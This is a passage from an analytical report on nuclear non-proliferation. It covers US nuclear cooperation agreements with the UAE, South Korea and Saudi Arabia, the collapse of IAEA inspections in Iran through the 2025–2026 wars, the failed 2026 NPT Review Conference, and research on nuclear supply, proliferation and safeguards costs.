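Before a country can buy American reactors or fuel, it needs a cooperation agreement with the United States under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The terms have varied a good deal between buyers, as the Arms Control Association's account of three agreements shows.

| | United Arab Emirates, 2009 | South Korea, 2015 | Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
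| Additional Protocol | Required | Already in force | Not required |
| Enriching uranium | Renounced | Below 20 per cent, if a joint commission agrees | Up to 5 per cent if both sides agree after a two-year study; up to 20 per cent after another study |
| Transfer of American enrichment technology | No | No | Possible |

The Emirati agreement became known as the gold standard. The Emirates gave up what many non-aligned states regard as a right under Article IV, and in return they could start a nuclear industry quickly and without much suspicion. A South Korean company built them four reactors, which now produce about a quarter of their electricity. The Emirates also insisted on a clause that lets them ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another non-nuclear state in the Middle East better terms. Saudi Arabia has now tested that clause.

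The United States and Saudi Arabia had been negotiating a nuclear deal for more than a decade, but the talks had stalled because the Saudis would neither accept the Additional Protocol nor renounce enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands. Ministers signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review. The agreement takes effect when the review ends unless Congress blocks it. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to take effect later that month, but warned that the Congress elected in November, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could still obstruct it.

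President Donald Trump has made the agreement's meaning less certain. The day after the signing was announced, he posted that approval was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognised Israel. The text contains no such condition. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*, he also wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material", although the text sets out a path to enrichment. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study does not favour enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

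Instead of the Protocol, the two governments wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. At sites where they cooperate, Saudi Arabia must describe every building, allow inspections at 24 hours' notice and let inspectors take environmental samples. Elsewhere in the country the ordinary safeguards agreement applies, and inspectors gain no right to visit undeclared sites. This gap is odd because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

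Critics worry as much about the precedent. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other states may now ask for enrichment and refuse the Protocol, and may make the same demands of other suppliers. The Emirates have grounds to reopen their agreement. Iran, which has always objected to being singled out, can ask why it should accept more inspection than Saudi Arabia. The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the suppliers' 2011 rule. An American lawyer could probably defend it by citing the phrase "appropriate safeguards agreements," which was added for Brazil, since the rule mentions regional arrangements only as an example.

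The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the deal upholds "the highest standards" of non-proliferation, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out the Protocol. The administration's supporters argue more persuasively that Russia or China would otherwise supply the Saudis with fewer conditions, though both countries belong to the suppliers' group and neither has so far sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. The most useful endorsement came from the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, who called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" on 18 November, as Murphy reported for Reuters in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (2026).

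Grossi is comparing the agreement with Saudi Arabia's earlier terms, while the critics are comparing it with the Additional Protocol. Until 2024 Saudi Arabia had a small quantities protocol, which exempts countries with almost no nuclear material from most inspection. The new terms give the IAEA far more authority than that, but less than the Additional Protocol would. It is impossible to know whether the United States could have obtained the Protocol by holding out longer, though it had already held out for ten years without getting it.

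South Korea followed the Saudi talks closely. It has one of the world's largest nuclear power industries but depends on foreign companies for enriched fuel, and it had long asked Washington for advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Kim (2026) writes in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium* that South Korea failed to get this consent when the two countries revised their agreement in 2015. Trump reversed the American position in November 2025. The two governments opened formal talks on 2 June 2026, according to Park (2026) in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines as Seoul steps up peninsula*, and are still negotiating how much uranium South Korea may enrich with its own technology.

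South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines. A Section 123 agreement bars any military use of American material, so Seoul is seeking a separate arrangement under another section of the same Act. On 6 November its arms procurement agency approved a plan to start the project in 2027 and put the first boat into service in the late 2030s. But Bahk (2026), in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, reports that the government had not yet secured the American fuel and that the two sides had held only one vice-ministerial consultation.

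South Korean officials can point out that their country has the Protocol, the broader conclusion and a real need for fuel. Saudi Arabia had none of these when it signed. But South Korea hid enrichment experiments from the IAEA until 2004, and for years most South Koreans have told pollsters that they want their own nuclear weapons. In 1992 the two Koreas promised each other not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke that promise long ago, and South Korea would break it too if it built such a plant.

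## What Iran's case did to the value of being inspected, 2003–2026

Governments accepted the Additional Protocol mostly to reassure their neighbours and be reassured in return. Iran is the hardest test of what that reassurance is worth. It has belonged to the NPT since 1970, and for five years from 2016 it accepted closer inspection than any other member. In June 2025 and again in 2026, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran and bombed nuclear plants that were under IAEA safeguards.

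### Voluntary inspections, 2003–2006

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors following up in 2003 learned that Iran had worked on enrichment for 18 years without telling the IAEA. That October, to keep the matter away from the Security Council, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, sign the Additional Protocol and apply it without waiting for parliament to ratify it. In return the Europeans would negotiate over technology and trade.

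Inspectors used the Protocol's wider access for a little over two years. They traced most of the highly enriched particles they had found to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan, which supported Iran's account, but they could not rule out other hidden work. In August 2005 the Europeans made an offer that required Iran to give up making its own fuel. Iran rejected it and restarted its uranium conversion plant. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol. When it also ignored the Council's demand to halt enrichment, the Council imposed a series of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

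The Board had treated South Korea more gently in 2004. It had reason to, since South Korea's hidden experiments involved tiny quantities and Iran was building an industrial plant. Still, Iranian officials could see that an American ally had faced very mild consequences after disclosing its experiments.

### Monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits and inspections well beyond anything the NPT requires:

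| What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 working centrifuges at Natanz, down from some 19,000 installed in the country | 10 years |
| No uranium enriched above 3.67 per cent, and a stockpile of at most 300 kg | 15 years |
| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium from the mills | 25 years |
| The Additional Protocol, applied provisionally | Iran to seek ratification within 8 years |

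If Iran refused inspectors access to a suspicious site, a commission with a Western majority could order it to let them in, and the whole process was limited to 24 days.

In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and dismantled the extra centrifuges. The United Nations, the European Union and the United States then lifted their nuclear sanctions. Iran recovered frozen funds and roughly doubled its oil exports within a year, although many foreign banks stayed away for fear of the remaining American sanctions. If any other party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A Western permanent member could veto that vote.

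President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Better inspections could not have resolved either objection. American sanctions returned that year and also frightened off European companies. European governments created a channel to keep some trade going, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods.

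Iran waited a year and then began exceeding the limits step by step. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, and Iran's parliament responded with a law to cut back inspections. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. Two months later it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a level no power reactor needs.

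Inspectors kept their ordinary access to Natanz and Fordow, the two main enrichment plants, and went on measuring the uranium there. But they could no longer monitor the workshops that made centrifuges, so they could not tell how many Iran had built or whether some had gone to a plant they did not know about.

### From the Board's finding to a second war

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in 20 years, based on uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that since 2019 Iran had given no "technically credible answers" about where the material came from or where it was now. Also on 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel started bombing that morning. The United States joined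 on 22 June, and when the fighting stopped two days later, the three enrichment plants known to be operating had been destroyed or badly damaged.

Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). It later let inspectors back into undamaged sites. In August Britain, France and Germany began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, but offered to delay it if Iran reopened the bombed sites, accounted for its uranium and negotiated with Washington. Iran did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned in late September. In November the IAEA's Board passed a resolution demanding that Iran comply "fully and without qualification", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

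On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. They aimed mainly at military targets, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that the war also damaged nuclear facilities. By early July the two sides had announced a memorandum to end the fighting, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. It left the nuclear terms to 60 more days of talks, but that period ended in August without a deal. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026) records that the two sides had not even agreed on whether Iran had promised to admit inspectors to its most sensitive sites.

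On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, as it had in 2006. That week American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) adds that new UN penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

### What inspectors can see in December 2026

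IAEA inspectors now have very little access to Iran's nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only plant they inspected in the quarter before the Board's November meeting was the Russian-fuelled power station at Bushehr. They have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025.

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent is 440.9 kilograms, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly enough for one bomb, so its head, Grossi, speaks of as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They have not seen it for almost 18 months, and Iran has not said what happened to it.

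Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan either. Diplomats think it is in a tunnel complex that was among the targets in 2025, but the IAEA wrote in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, but affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume them when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, had argued in September that the bombing made safe access "materially impossible". The four Western governments replied that Grossi saw no technical obstacle. Iran's president,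 Masoud Pezeshkian, seemed to treat the question as political when he told Fox News that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

Iran remains in the treaty. Its foreign ministry said on 23 November that it had not decided to leave, according to *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, had earlier said Iran might withdraw if the attacks resumed. Members of parliament have been working on withdrawal since at least September, when they submitted a bill to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Article X requires three months' notice to leave. For now, Iran keeps a member's rights and is still legally required to admit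 inspectors, which it is not doing.

### The case that inspection gave Iran no protection

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued in October that Iran had kept its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and still suffered the worst kind of military attack (Sputnik Iran, *بقائی*, 2026). On this view, a country that opens its plants to inspectors gives up secrecy and gets no protection from being bombed in return. Iran's attackers were Israel, a nuclear power outside the treaty, and the United States, which helped write it. North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003, expelled the inspectors and built bombs, has not been attacked.

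Baghaei's claim of full compliance is false, given 18 years of undeclared enrichment and the Board's findings of 2005 and 2025, but the argument does not depend on that claim. Inspectors were working at the Iranian plants until the week of the attack, and Grossi said a few days later that they had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. American intelligence agencies had reached a similar conclusion that spring. Iraq had a similar experience in 1981, when Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council condemned the raid but imposed no penalty.

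The events of 2018 may matter even more to another government considering inspection, because the inspections worked and the United States disregarded the results. Iran had accepted the strictest monitoring in the world and the IAEA was confirming its compliance, but the United States reimposed sanctions anyway.

On the other hand, nobody bombed Iran while the deal was in full operation. That period lasted barely two years and depended on who was US president, so it is weak evidence that inspection deters attack.

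### Did inspectors help choose the targets?

Iranian officials accused the IAEA in June 2025 of passing secrets to Israel, which the agency denied. In November 2026, after Washington offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme, Iran wrote to the IAEA about the need to keep what inspectors learn from being "disclosed, misused or exploited". Neither complaint shows that inspection data reached anyone choosing targets, and nor does any other public evidence. That absence is only weak evidence that no data did, since governments do not publish the sources of their target lists.

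The attackers did not need inspectors to find the main plants. Exiles had exposed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders announced the existence of Fordow in 2009 from their own intelligence. Israel also killed nuclear scientists in their homes, whose addresses inspectors do not collect. The Isfahan plant is a particularly poor example for Iran's argument because Iran declared it one day before the bombing, when the attackers must already have chosen most of their targets.

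Other facts make the worry more reasonable. The IAEA's quarterly reports on Iran described the machines installed at each plant, sometimes hall by hall. The reports went to every IAEA member, including Israel and the United States, and usually reached the press within hours. Israel also bombed two centrifuge workshops, in Karaj and Tehran, that the IAEA had monitored under the 2015 deal. In 1999, American officials told reporters that US intelligence services had used a UN inspection commission in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. That commission was separate from the IAEA, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors has little reason to care about the difference.

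Inspection probably added some detail to what Israel and the United States already knew. A country with a weaker or less determined enemy would give away relatively more by accepting inspection. The 1971 confidentiality rule covers what an inspector may pass on, but it does not stop a state from using a report it receives as a member.

### The case that Iran brought the attack on itself

Western governments base their case on Iran's conduct. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said in their statement introducing the Board's June 2026 resolution that Iran had left serious safeguards questions open for more than six years (UK government, 2026). Iran had hidden an enrichment programme once and could have been hiding another. It had dropped the Additional Protocol, the inspectors' best tool for finding one, and had stockpiled uranium close to weapons grade without a convincing civil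 use. Nobody outside Iran could therefore be sure how near it was to a bomb. The American ambassador to the IAEA, Wells Griffith, said in September that "safeguards obligations are not optional".

On this account, Iran shows only what happens to a country that refuses to be inspected properly. Japan enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium, but it has the Protocol and the IAEA's broader conclusion, and no one threatens to bomb it. But Japan is also an American ally. Egypt, Brazil and Syria have all refused the Protocol. Israel bombed Syria in 2007, over a reactor Syria had not declared, and has left the other two alone. So refusing inspection does not by itself explain who gets attacked, and having an enemy able to bomb the country explains more.

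The timing does not fit well either. The Board's finding came one day before the attack, but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said afterwards that he had ordered preparations in November 2024. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on 15 June. The traces that the Board complained about probably came from work that Iran had stopped by 2003, while Israel and the United States were worried about the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Iran had declared and inspectors had weighed. The treaty's remedy for a breach is a report to the Security Council, not military action. The IAEA's members had declared decades earlier that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

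Iran's breaches do explain why so few governments came to its aid. The breaches also gave the attackers an argument they would not have had against a country with a clean record. It is impossible to know whether full inspection after 2018 would have prevented the war. It would have removed the doubt about hidden centrifuges, but it would not have satisfied Washington, which by the spring of 2025 was demanding that Iran stop enriching altogether.

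Najafi told the Board in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, as Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports. He is largely right about the period since June 2025, because the bombing ended the inspectors' knowledge of the stockpile. His argument is weaker for the traces found in 2019 and the access that Iran withdrew in 2021.

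### The Review Conference of 2026

The treaty's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, starting two months after the war began. On the first day the United States objected at length when the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an earlier version of the conference's outcome document condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's safeguarded facilities. The eight-page final draft omitted this condemnation, and its paragraph 15 contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping this sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of the condemnation.

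Article II already forbids Iran, like more than 180 other states, to acquire nuclear weapons for as long as it is a member. The sentence mattered because it singled out Iran in a document that would no longer mention who had bombed whom. Western delegations had a fair point that the Board had found Iran, not the others, in breach. But by recording the breach and leaving out the attacks, the conference would have signaled to every inspected state that only the breach was a matter for the treaty.

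The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the draft forward. He told reporters that no single state had blocked it. He said he had seen that there was no consensus and wanted to stay neutral. He named paragraph 15 as "a very important reason" among several, and called the result "disastrous for this regime". It was the third conference in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States had refused a new plan for the Middle East conference that never met in 2012, and in 2022 Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying.

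Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, because a regional dispute prevented agreement at each of the last three. Avoiding these issues would make agreement easier, but it would be hard to persuade non-nuclear states that an attack on inspected plants is a regional issue.

### How other states have responded

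Hanson (2026) wrote *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* while delegates were still meeting. Hanson describes the campaign against Iran as a blow to every part of the treaty and says it has deepened the Global South's sense of grievance. Hanson also finds that middle powers that used to mediate between nuclear and non-nuclear states now tend to side with the nuclear powers' allies.

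Non-aligned governments have mostly protested without changing what they do. In July 2025 the BRICS countries, including Brazil, India, South Africa, Egypt and Indonesia, condemned the strikes but named neither Israel nor the United States. That September Iran, China, Russia and a few others asked the IAEA's General Conference to prohibit attacks on safeguarded facilities. They withdrew the proposal after American diplomats lobbied against it and hinted at cuts to the agency's funding.

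The votes on the Board are more surprising. Its membership stayed the same from November 2025 to early September 2026, and it voted on Iran three times:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: Iran must comply fully | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026: Iran must give information and access urgently | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026: report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

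Only Russia, China and Niger voted against. Support grew by four votes while the resolutions became harsher and the United States was at war with Iran. Voting against Iran's conduct does not imply support for bombing it, and American pressure may have won some of the four extra votes. But if governments had concluded that Iran was right to shut inspectors out, more of them would presumably have abstained over time. No other state has followed Iran in threatening to leave the treaty over the attacks.

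## What studies and budgets show about gains and losses

In 1995, NPT members argued over whether non-nuclear states had received the technology they were promised, and both sides relied mostly on examples. Political scientists have since counted supply agreements, weapons programmes and sanctions across many countries and decades. Their results are relevant to two of the gains a state could expect from the treaty, nuclear technology and its neighbours' restraint, but there is much less evidence on the losses.

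### Who gets nuclear agreements

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, the political scientist Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong evidence that suppliers favour countries that are politically useful to them, and very little evidence that they reward countries for renouncing nuclear weapons.

In the 2008 dissertation version of the study, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann paired each of 23 supplier countries with every country that might buy from it. For each pair and year, he recorded whether the two had signed an agreement to supply nuclear goods or knowledge, which gave him about 140,000 cases. He then used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor changed the odds of signing when the others stayed the same. He controlled for wealth, distance and the buyer's existing nuclear resources,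 among other things.

| Buyer's situation | Chance of an agreement in a given year if not | Chance if so |
|---|---|---|
| Military ally of the supplier | 0.34% | 0.67% |
| Rival of a superpower | 0.34% | 0.52% |
| In a military dispute with the supplier | 0.36% | 0.13% |
| At least exploring nuclear weapons | 0.34% | 0.52% |
| Member of the NPT | 0.40% | 0.32% |

The chances of an agreement are all low because most pairs of countries sign nothing in most years. An alliance doubled that chance, while treaty membership reduced it by a fifth. The buyer's own nuclear resources mattered most. A country somewhat above average in uranium deposits, engineers and similar assets had a 0.48 per cent chance, and one somewhat below average had a 0.09 per cent chance. Countries with little nuclear industry, which Article IV was supposed to help most, were therefore the least likely to get an agreement.

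Fuhrmann concluded that the nuclear-weapon states did not seem to be keeping their promise to supply treaty members, though he warned against reading too much into this. His further tests show that the warning was justified. The main analysis starts in 1950, so for two decades it counts every buyer as a non-member because the treaty did not yet exist. From 1970 to 1991, membership made no measurable difference. After 1992, it again lowered the odds of being supplied, but nearly every country had joined by then, so that result depends on a few unusual non-members.

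Fuhrmann got the opposite result in another test, which counted each agreement as lasting 15 years, the typical term, instead of counting only the year of signing. In this test, membership raised the odds of an agreement by about half. In the dissertation, Fuhrmann calls these results virtually identical to the main ones and does not discuss the reversal. Both results could be right, since a member that already has an agreement in force has less need to sign another. But they do not support a firm claim that joining the treaty helped or hurt a country's access to technology.

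The evidence on alliances is stronger, at least for the Cold War. In the 15-year test, an ally's odds of having an agreement were more than three times those of a non-ally. But after 1992, allies were slightly less likely than others to sign new agreements, perhaps because suppliers had less need to hold their alliances together. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that a supplier's strategic position, not economic motives, explained whether it gave other countries sensitive nuclear help, the most dangerous kind of export. In ordinary reactor sales, such as West Germany's to Brazil, commercial competition probably matters more.

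Counting agreements is an imperfect measure because agreements don't always lead to deliveries, as Brazil found with its German reactors. But the counts support the non-aligned states' suspicion that passing inspections did not determine who could buy. Britain and Australia were also partly right in 1995 to blame the lack of nuclear industry in many developing countries.

### Whether civil help leads to weapons

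Suppliers often justify limiting what they share by arguing that civil nuclear technology helps countries build bombs. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and eventually to acquire weapons, even when the help seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported something similar in 2014 about technical cooperation, the IAEA's own assistance to states. Most of these projects involve medicine, farming, water or safety, but some concern the nuclear fuel cycle. They found that states receiving fuel-cycle projects were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons since 1972. If the projects were the cause, the IAEA was creating some of the risk that its inspectors are supposed to watch for.

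The difficulty is that a government that wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for fuel-cycle help first. There is a sign of this in Fuhrmann's supply data, where countries exploring nuclear weapons were about 50% more likely than others to obtain agreements. He thought they probably had the greatest demand, and that suppliers may not have known their plans. Researchers can try to reduce this problem by measuring assistance before the weapons programme begins, but a government may have intended to build a bomb years before the earliest date outsiders can establish.

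Hymans (2011) disputes the conclusion more directly. Using the case of Yugoslavia under Tito, he argues that civil cooperation can hold back a developing country's ability to make weapons, because a poor country has few nuclear scientists and foreign contacts can give them other careers. One country cannot overturn a pattern found in many, but it shows why the same assistance might have different effects in different places. In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) examined attempts to end weapons programmes between 1945 and 2012 and found that lasting cooperation worked better than coercion. This is compatible with Fuhrmann's result, since assistance might help a programme start and the prospect of losing that assistance might later help stop one.

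IAEA assistance also seems to work partly as a reward. Countries whose foreign policies differ from America's tend to receive more when they sit on the IAEA's Board or after they make significant concessions on nuclear weapons. For such a country, the bargaining power of a Board seat may be worth more than a good inspection record.

### Whether joining keeps countries from seeking weapons

A state that renounces nuclear weapons gains security only if the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) also restrains others. More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them now. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty.

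These facts do not show that the treaty was the cause. Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons gave up little by joining, so they would have had a better record than outsiders even if the treaty had no effect. India wanted to keep its option to build a bomb, so comparing it with a country like New Zealand shows how their intentions differed rather than what ratification did.

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from countries' general willingness to accept treaty commitments. They estimated that willingness from each country's record of joining other international treaties, then compared countries with similar estimates that had and had not ratified the NPT. Countries that had ratified were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting the weapons' spread.

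This method is better than simply comparing members with outsiders, but it may not remove the problem. A country's willingness to join treaties on trade or human rights is only a rough guide to whether its government wants nuclear weapons. Two governments with the same treaty record could have very different intentions toward their neighbours, and the one planning a weapon would be more likely to stay out.

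Earlier studies also disagreed. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reprints Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 statistical studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The essay discusses whether statistics can settle the matter, and there are good reasons to doubt that they can. Nearly every country has joined, so there are few non-members to compare them with, and those few have unusually dangerous neighbours. The treaty can also change the behaviour of countries that have not ratified it. If Argentina stayed out but felt safer because most of the world had renounced nuclear weapons, a comparison of members with non-members would miss that benefit.

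The treaty therefore probably helped, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate reliably how much. The evidence is also stronger for the average country than for a country in a particular region. Japan, for example, joined a treaty that restrained South Korea but ultimately did not restrain North Korea.

### Restraint enforced by two superpowers

In 2015, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued instead that the treaty works because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to enforce it. Most countries preferred a world with few nuclear powers and were willing to give up nuclear weapons if others did. A few wanted the weapons regardless, and the superpowers had to pressure them. This was feasible only because there were few such countries. The treaty needed both the bargain with most countries and the coercion of the rest.

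The two superpowers rewarded and threatened some of their own allies and clients to make them sign the treaty. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against records of the negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They found support for it and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation.

Historians have questioned parts of this account. Coe and Vaynman say that trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union, led the superpowers to cooperate. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Leopoldo Nuti says he thinks the Soviet Union was mainly worried about Germany throughout, and that both powers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. The record of the talks partly supports him, since the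 Soviet Union cared intensely about West Germany's access to nuclear weapons. But he does not deny that the superpowers colluded.

In the same collection, Julia Macdonald asked what would happen when one superpower had to handle enforcement alone, or when a rising power such as China did not want to help. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American pressure against proliferation is becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute, a Washington group that favours military restraint, warned in a January 2026 brief that a three-way arms race was giving countries without nuclear weapons more reason to build them. If the collusion theory is right, Russia and China's refusal to back the United States over Iran threatens the treaty more than a failed review conference does.

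Enforcement has also been uneven. Kaplow (2015) found that which non-proliferation agreements a country has joined significantly affects whether other governments will take costly measures against it if it seeks nuclear weapons. His explanation is that these memberships reveal how much a country values non-proliferation, and therefore whether punishment is likely to change its behaviour. South Korea's mild treatment in 2004 fits this explanation, because the country had just brought the Additional Protocol into force, but its alliance with the United States could explain the treatment equally well.

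If ratification itself restrains governments, through inspections and domestic politics, a non-nuclear state can rely somewhat on a neighbour's signature even when the great powers are quarrelling. If the restraint comes mostly from superpower pressure, it can rely on that signature less than it could in 1975. Researchers cannot yet tell which account is closer to the truth, because most of their data come from years when Washington and Moscow were cooperating on non-proliferation.

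### What the IAEA spends and where inspectors go

In the early 2020s the IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, just under 40% of the total. The target for voluntary payments to its Technical Cooperation Fund was about €90 million. Members usually paid more than 90% of the target, although some paid late. Assistance has grown greatly since 1968. Inspections still have more secure funding than assistance, as developing countries complained in 1995, but voluntary payments fall short by less than the complaint suggests.

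More than 140 countries share the €90 million for assistance. That is about €600,000 per country, enough for equipment and training but not for a power reactor. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* reports that some governments in the Global South have distanced themselves from the IAEA because they cannot see how it could help them. It attributes this partly to governments that have overemphasised the agency's role as a nuclear watchdog.

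In the same period, inspectors made around 3,000 visits and spent some 14,000 days in the field each year. The safeguards budget works out to almost €11,000 per field day, though much of it pays for laboratories, equipment and analysis in Vienna. Safeguards are still cheap compared with the industry they cover. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty produce very roughly 800 million megawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, so the IAEA's safeguards spending amounts to about €0.20 per megawatt-hour, while electricity in Europe usually sells for tens of euros.

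The IAEA keeps most of its country-by-country inspection data confidential, so no reliable public ranking of countries by inspection effort exists for 2026. In the treaty's early decades, inspectors went mostly to the countries with the most nuclear material, but Iran later became an exception. While the 2015 deal was in force, inspectors spent about 3,000 days a year there, more than a fifth of their total time in the field, although Iran had only one operating nuclear power station.

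### What plants pay and whether secrets leak

The €150 million does not include what plant operators spend, and there seems to be no public estimate of that across countries. Operators have to keep detailed accounts, make room for cameras and seals, and provide staff to escort inspectors. Fuel plants also have to stop or slow production, usually once a year, so that inspectors can check the whole inventory. Some of this would happen without the treaty, because a company wants to know where its uranium is and its government requires it to keep the material safe. It is therefore hard to tell which costs international inspection adds.

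The burden of inspection probably varies widely between types of facility. Inspectors can count the fuel at a power reactor because it comes in large numbered assemblies. A reprocessing plant handles dissolved plutonium in pipes and tanks, and at the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, inspectors needed their own on-site laboratory to analyse samples. An industry average would therefore be a poor estimate of what inspection costs a plant like Rokkasho.

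In 1967, one of the industrial states' greatest fears was that IAEA inspectors would pass companies' trade secrets to competitors. No public record documents a case of this. The best-known theft of centrifuge technology came from inside the industry. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took designs to Pakistan and used them for its weapons programme.

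The lack of known cases is encouraging but not conclusive, because a company that lost a secret might never find out how, and both the company and the IAEA would have reasons to keep quiet. Still, after more than fifty years of inspections in competitive industries, a serious and repeated problem would probably have become public. The 1971 rules may partly explain the lack of cases, since they kept inspectors away from many of the processes that companies wanted to protect. The record is therefore weaker evidence about inspection without those limits.

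### Japan, Brazil and Nigeria compared

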